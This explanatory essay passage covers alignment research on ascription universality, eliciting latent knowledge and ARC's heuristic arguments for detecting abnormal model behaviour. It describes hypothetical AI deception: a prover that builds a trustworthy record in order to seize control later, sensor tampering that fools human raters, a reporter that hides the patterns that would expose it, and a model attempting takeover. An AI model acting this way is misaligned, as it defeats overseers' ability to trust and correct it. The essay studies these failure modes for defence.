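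Even an overseer that could understand every computation might need too many resources to do it. Alex Zhu's *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* raises this problem using the example of Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician who compiled nearly 3,900 results. Almost all were correct, but he often could not say how he had found them. A friend once gave him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of one house have the same sum as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction, a fraction with further fractions nested in its denominator, that solved all such problems. He said he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, had asked himself which one, and "the answer came to my mind".

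Anyone can check that the answer to the original puzzle is house 204 on a street of 288, because the house numbers on each side add up to 20,706. Zhu accepts that people who break their reasoning into explicit steps can verify results like this. But no mathematician since Ramanujan has thought the way he did, and Zhu sees no reason why a tree of humans passing each other written subquestions could reproduce Ramanujan's intuitions. If the tree can't, it may not dominate an AI theorem-prover that works as he did.

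Wei Dai guessed that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the theorem-prover, and thought this plausible, but he objected that it might take too much computation. Christiano hoped that the overseer would need only k times the computation's budget N, and Dai saw no reason to expect reverse engineering to stay within that limit. The overseer might have to untangle convoluted algorithms and develop new theory to explain them. For a Ramanujan-like prover, it might first need a good theory of logical uncertainty, which concerns how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Dai thought the computation required could easily grow faster than N, or even faster than any fixed power of N. For a computation of a million steps, an overseer with k = 10 needs ten million steps, but if the requirement grows with the square of N, it needs a trillion.

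A practical overseer has to search for an explanation and then work through it. An idealised overseer, being perfectly optimised, can skip the search but still has to work through the explanation, and Christiano concedes that a comprehensible argument may be much larger than the method it supports.

Dai's second objection was about training, which ordinarily adjusts a model by small steps towards higher reward. If the overseer understands everything the model does, then training amounts to programming the model by hand, and that seems unlikely to compete with machine learning that has no such restriction. Christiano replied that the overseer needs to know what facts the model knows, which is less than fully understanding what it is doing. He gave the example of linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. The fitted line probably doesn't know anything its user doesn't, yet running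 a regression is far easier than designing the line by hand. This answers the claim that oversight is always as laborious as programming, but it doesn't show that the extra work stays proportional to N for a system like the Ramanujan prover, and Christiano gave no argument that it does.

### When a good record is not enough

Christiano also denied that the overseer has to reproduce every intuition. He wrote that a universal reasoner is allowed to use one "because it works". If a prover's hunches about theorems keep turning out to be right, the overseer can rely on the prover's next hunch about a theorem. The overseer takes on an extra obligation only when the hunches also imply things that nobody can check against the same record. Even then, it may be able to extend its trust by arguing that "this process produces true statements" is a simpler hypothesis than "this process produces true statements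 only when I can check them".

Dai worried that the second hypothesis might keep a probability of almost 50%, which would be dangerous in a scheme that relies repeatedly on such judgements. Christiano asked where the 50% came from. He added that a process that is reliable only where someone checks it is probably not catastrophic unless it is also working to push the system off course. The figure does seem arbitrary, but further correct theorems would not change the relative probability of the two hypotheses, because both predict a perfect record on the checked statements. That relative probability depends entirely on the overseer's initial preference for the simpler hypothesis.

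Christiano's reply doesn't cover a process that tells the truth in order to be trusted. Suppose a prover delivers correct theorems for years because it is waiting for a question on which a false answer would give it control of something valuable. Its record is the same as an honest prover's, so the overseer has to find the plan inside the prover. Christiano refers back to the simulation and the table of probabilities to suggest how the overseer might do this. He admitted that there was "a lot of fuzziness" here and considered it one of the big questions for whether ascription universality is possible.

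### The lookup table

Hubinger showed in *Nuances with ascription universality* that looking inside the finished system may not be enough either. His example, which draws on points made by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, starts with an AI system that deceives its programmers. Someone records what it would output for every possible input and replaces it with a table of those outputs. The table gives the same deceptive outputs as the original, but an overseer that searches it for hidden reasoning will find none, and might conclude that it is safe.

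Hubinger worried that training could produce a model similar to a gigantic table, one that does no scheming itself but has absorbed responses that a scheming process selected. He thought this could happen in amplification, when a powerful combination of humans and models trains the next model.

Christiano answered that the table itself is easy to dominate, and that when judging whether it dominates the table, the overseer can ignore any malicious thinking that went into the table's design. Developers should care about the training process that produced the table, which may be hard to dominate. In the first three of his four cases, C already includes the search that found f as well as f itself.

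This reply works if the observer considers the table without its history. If she learns that a capable system filled it in, she has reason to take its entries seriously. Including the history is the right correction, but it makes the overseer's job much larger. Hubinger pointed out that researchers who could make every part of a finished model transparent might still be unable to guarantee universality unless they made the model's training equally transparent.

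### The problems Shimi left open

Shimi ends his essay with two kinds of open problems. He calls the first kind "open theory problems" and considers universality itself to be one. The second kind, "open concrete problems", are more conventional questions about ascription universality as Christiano defined it.

Shimi raises several theoretical questions throughout the essay. He asks what it means to understand a computation, if Christiano's formula doesn't capture it, and what makes an ascription of beliefs reasonable. He also asks how much an overseer can understand with a given amount of time and information, and how much it would need at minimum to understand a computation completely. Dai's objection about the resources required is a special case of that question. A proof that the minimum grows much faster than the computation would rule out the efficient overseers that Christiano wanted.

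The essay's more concrete difficulties come from the formula. Shimi finds even the overseer's beliefs awkward to formalize, and he also doesn't resolve his doubt about relying on a single observer's point of view.

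## From universality to ARC's heuristic arguments

By the end of 2021 Christiano was working at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) on a narrower problem than universality. The problem, known as ELK, is how to train a model to report what it has worked out about things people cannot see (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021, *Eliciting latent knowledge*).

Their main example is an AI system that controls the sensors and machinery of a vault holding a diamond. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed plan, and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate how good the predicted footage looks, and the system carries out the plan with the highest rating. Many plans are too complicated for people to understand, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while a doctored camera keeps showing it in place. People would give that footage a top rating. But the predictor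 must have represented the tampering somewhere to predict what the camera would show afterwards.

The obvious remedy is to add a "reporter", a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?". Developers can train it on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and people can tell what happened. But two different reporters would do equally well in that training. The "direct translator" translates the predictor's internal model of the room into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. They give the same answers as long as people are right, but different answers when the tampering is good enough to fool people. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, which reproduces those mistakes.

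Christiano and colleagues tried various penalties to favour a direct translator over a human simulator. A penalty for slow answers can fail because translating a very detailed model of the world may take more computation than imitating a person. Another penalty targets odd correlations between a reporter's answers. Suppose that certain plans have a 49% chance of tampering with the camera and, independently, a 1% chance of stopping the thief. The diamond then looks safe about half the time. People put the chance of tampering at only 1%, so they find tampering and real safety equally good explanations of safe-looking footage. A human simulator therefore reports each about 25% of the time but hardly ever both. A direct translator doesn't produce this pattern, so developers could penalise the pattern. But a bad reporter could search for the correlations that would expose it and adjust its answers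 to hide them.

ELK requires less than universality, because a reporter only has to report what the predictor has already computed. This would ease Wei Dai's worry about extra computation, since the reporter shares the predictor's work instead of repeating it. ELK still leaves open what a program "knows", but the ELK report makes the question manageable with a test case. It assumes that the predictor predicts using a Bayes net, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities, so that its knowledge is the probabilities it assigns to those variables.

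### What training on answers cannot guarantee

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026), Friedl, Ward and colleagues turned the worry about the human simulator into a theorem. They count an answer as honest if the agent considers it the most probable. An agent is "robustly capable" if it chooses the available policy that does best on its training reward, however circumstances change. An evaluator rewards each answer that matches the evaluator's own best guess.

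In one of their examples, an agent learns to judge whether computer code is correct. An engineer labels all the training examples correctly. The agent might learn to predict either whether code is correct or how the engineer would label it. Nobody can tell which it learned until it judges code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

They prove two results about this situation. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, then every robustly capable agent is an "evaluation simulator", their general term for a human simulator. If the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, a training method may still produce an evaluation simulator if it is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training cases.

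The second result depends heavily on that proviso. Real training favours some solutions over others, and the penalties in the ELK report were attempts to make it favour the honest one. The theorem also shows only that a simulator is possible, not how likely it is. The other assumptions make the developers' task easier. The developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, and every question refers unambiguously to one of those variables, so the problem arises even when there is nothing difficult to translate.

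A universal overseer would solve this problem, because an agent simulating an evaluator that knows everything the agent knows would give honest answers, or something very close to them. But no one has such an overseer. Friedl and colleagues suggest instead basing the feedback on what happens inside the agent as well as on its answers. ARC had been pursuing a mathematical version of that idea since 2022.

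### Arguments that are not proofs

That year Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu published *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, about a kind of reasoning mathematicians use when they have no proof. For example, they use it to estimate how often twin primes occur. A number n near one million has about a 1 in 13.82 chance of being prime. With no reason to think that whether n is prime is related to whether n + 2 is, they presume the two are independent and multiply the chances, which gives about a 1 in 191 chance that both are prime.

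If n is odd then so is n + 2, and allowing for that doubles the estimate to about 1 in 95. Correcting for divisibility by 3 lowers it to about 1 in 127, because 3 divides neither number only 1/3 of the time, rather than the 4/9 that independence would imply. Making the same correction for 5, 7 and every larger prime brings it to about 1 in 145. Each step is a heuristic argument, which doesn't prove how common twin primes are but supports an estimate until somebody points out a consideration it leaves out.

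ARC wanted an algorithm, a "heuristic estimator", that would do this for any quantity, including quantities that describe a neural network. One proposed use was to detect when a model produces a normal-looking output for an abnormal reason. The vault's camera normally shows a diamond because there is a diamond in front of it. If a plan leads to the same picture but that explanation no longer accounts for it, the system raises an alarm. This method doesn't require anyone to question the model, determine what it believes, or anticipate camera tampering. However, a harmless novelty such as a new lamp might also set off the alarm.

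Mike Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which gives his own view of its work, he says ARC has mostly set the idea aside while it works on explaining ordinary behaviour.

### Two resemblances to universality

The dominance formula closely resembles a condition in ARC's later work. Moving both terms to one side gives 𝔼[X − 𝔼¹[X] | Φ] = 0. The observer thus expects the overseer's errors to average out to zero, whatever nice fact she learns about the two sets of beliefs. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), Christiano and others at ARC argued that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If 𝔾(Y | π) is the estimate of Y given the argument π, the simplest version of this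 condition is 𝔾(Y − 𝔾(Y | π) | π) = 0. They also proposed stronger versions. In one, an estimator that has only some of the arguments should expect its estimate to stay the same, on average, once it has them all. In another, its errors should have no predictable relation to its other estimates.

The main difference from dominance is that a heuristic estimator is judged by its own estimates, not against another set of beliefs. An estimator that answers 0 to every question would pass, because it also estimates its own error as 0. This is the fortune-teller problem again, since the conditions require estimates to be consistent with each other but not to be good. The 2024 paper therefore also considered accuracy, meaning zero average error over some collection of problems, but found obstacles to achieving it.

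Shimi's conjecture that every good heuristic has a simple enough explanation also has a later counterpart. The mathematician Timothy Gowers gave the name "no-coincidence principle" to the idea that a striking mathematical pattern always has a reason. In 2025 Neyman stated a version that computer scientists could try to prove or refute. It concerns reversible circuits, whose input can always be recovered from the output. Suppose that in such a circuit on 3n bits, no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10 there are about a million such inputs, and each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing such an output if outputs were random. One would then expect about a thousand cases, so finding none would be an extraordinary coincidence.

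Neyman's conjecture is that a single polynomial-time checking algorithm V exists with two properties:

- For every circuit with this strange feature, some advice string, of length at most polynomial in the size of the circuit, makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

Polynomial means the time or length grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. The advice does not have to be a proof, because V may accept some circuits that lack the feature.

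The conjecture limits only the length of the advice, which could be incomprehensible to any human. This removes most of the tension between Shimi's view and Christiano's. Christiano could still doubt that every good method has an understandable argument behind it, yet expect each to have some explanation.

### Competing with sampling

In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (November 2025), Neyman described a new target for the programme. Suppose that developers have a detector that recognises catastrophic outputs and want to know how often a model produces one. If it does so once in 10¹⁸ inputs, no feasible amount of testing is likely to find an example. But suppose that a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one in a million chance. Developers who know this can estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples in total,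 and multiply the results.

The "matching sampling principle" generalises this. For every network architecture there should be an estimator 𝔾 such that, for every setting of the network's parameters, there is an explanation π, longer than the list of parameters by at most a constant factor, with which 𝔾 does the following for any tolerance ε:

1. It takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² random inputs.
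2. Its average squared error is no larger than the error that many random inputs would give.
3. It works "mechanistically", by deduction from the network's structure.

The average in the second condition covers many randomly chosen questions about the network. With only one question, π could simply state the answer.

Neyman illustrates the principle with a circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A naive argument gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 inputs. Perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to return 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only needs to include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, because the estimator can check the 1,024 cases itself.

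The estimator for each architecture is a fixed algorithm whose resources grow with the network, like Christiano's family of overseers A[C], but the principle also limits those resources, which universality did not. A variant for trained networks adds that finding the explanation should take at most a constant multiple of the network's training time, which Dai doubted anyone could achieve for a Ramanujan-like prover.

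The heuristic arguments approach no longer has an overseer that answers questions in English. The explanation may be as large and incomprehensible as the network, and only another algorithm reads it. In a discussion of his post *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) explained that the system would instead give a lower probability of victory in games where a chess program isn't trying to win, but would never report that the program isn't trying. Similarly, one could ask for the probability that an incident would look horribly wrong if somebody investigated it, and that probability should jump when a model starts trying to take over. He conceded that this fails if the model would get away with it even under investigation, and that dealing with such cases requires further philosophical work.

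The undefined word "reasonable" in Christiano's original proposal also has a successor, "mechanistic", which nobody at ARC can define. Winer's rule of thumb is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. Suppose a network with 30-bit inputs returns 1 on all hundred inputs tested, and a naive argument suggests an average of 0. A mechanistic estimator must then give 100/2³⁰, or about one in ten million, while sampling would give 1. The mechanistic estimate looks perverse if the network always returns 1, but ARC's position is that there must then be a short explanation, and that the estimator should not give 1 until that explanation is found. A deceptive model's good record is a poor guide to what it will do next, so there is some sense in refusing to extrapolate.

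ARC also intends to watch the network's training. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from the code beyond what the program outputs. If someone scrambled a network this way, studying the finished weights would be hopeless. Christiano had answered Hubinger's lookup-table example in much the same way.

### Results on random networks

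So far the principle has worked best on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (simple networks made of successive layers of units) with random weights. Their algorithm estimates a given network's average output over random inputs without running the network. It starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates approximately how each layer changes it. It tracks the averages, the correlations between pairs of units and, in versions that need more computation, relationships among three or four units at once.

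They proved that, for networks of fixed depth, their method needs time proportional to the width n to reach a given accuracy, while sampling needs time proportional to n². The proof covers only high-accuracy estimates and polynomial activation functions, although the experiments used the more common ReLU function. At a width of 256, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling.

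The results on rare events are closer to what ARC wants. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, the algorithm estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1 in 5,695 with a relative error under 30%. Sampling is useless there because that many samples would usually contain no such event. However, the comparisons count arithmetic operations, and in the current implementation some minor operations take up most of the running time.

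Trained networks are much harder. Christiano wrote in the discussion of *Returning to ARC* that ARC can't yet explain them, and that this is true "even for the simplest networks". Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, and this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. Earlier experiments on small language models were also discouraging. According to the summary of *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, methods that looked inside the models beat plain sampling but lost to sophisticated methods that didn't. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve on its algorithms for random networks, with a prize pool of at least $100,000 in the later rounds. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the project to a proof by induction in which random networks are part of the base case, and predicts that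 the inductive step will be much more difficult.

### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plans. His biggest worry, which he set out in 2025, was about facts that have no explanation inside the network. For example, a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" only because its training data did. If an explanation may include brute facts like that, it might also include "the model behaves well when asked to", which would make it useless for detecting deception. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which brute facts to allow.

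He also doubted that the search for explanations would use computation efficiently. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity accounts for both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might start rediscovering Newton's theory, and could use far more computation than training did before it found anything relevant to safety. A third difficulty was that explanations of a capable system have to mention goals. "The vault's AI is competent and wants the camera to show a diamond" is an equally good explanation of the footage whether or not the diamond is there.

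Christiano replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. ARC now aims to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation, and to accept brute facts only about the data. For example, the estimator should be able to work out how much losing its queen hurts a chess program's chances. The brute facts should be as simple as possible. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so no sensible learning process would adopt it as a basic fact. No one has to decide which details deserve an explanation, because the explanation covers the structure the network has learned, and the estimator handles the unstructured remainder by spending more time on it.

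This addresses the first two objections, but it makes the task bigger. Matolcsi had feared that explaining everything was too much to ask, and ARC now promises to explain everything. The separation between computation and data is also largely untested, and Winer admits that ARC has spent very little time on concrete problems involving real data. Christiano mostly agreed with the third objection. If an aligned system builds another AI to do its work, ARC's methods don't guarantee that the new one will be aligned.

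*Returning to ARC* reduces the programme to two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, to which he gives less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10%, before AI that is broadly better than people makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the programme is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.
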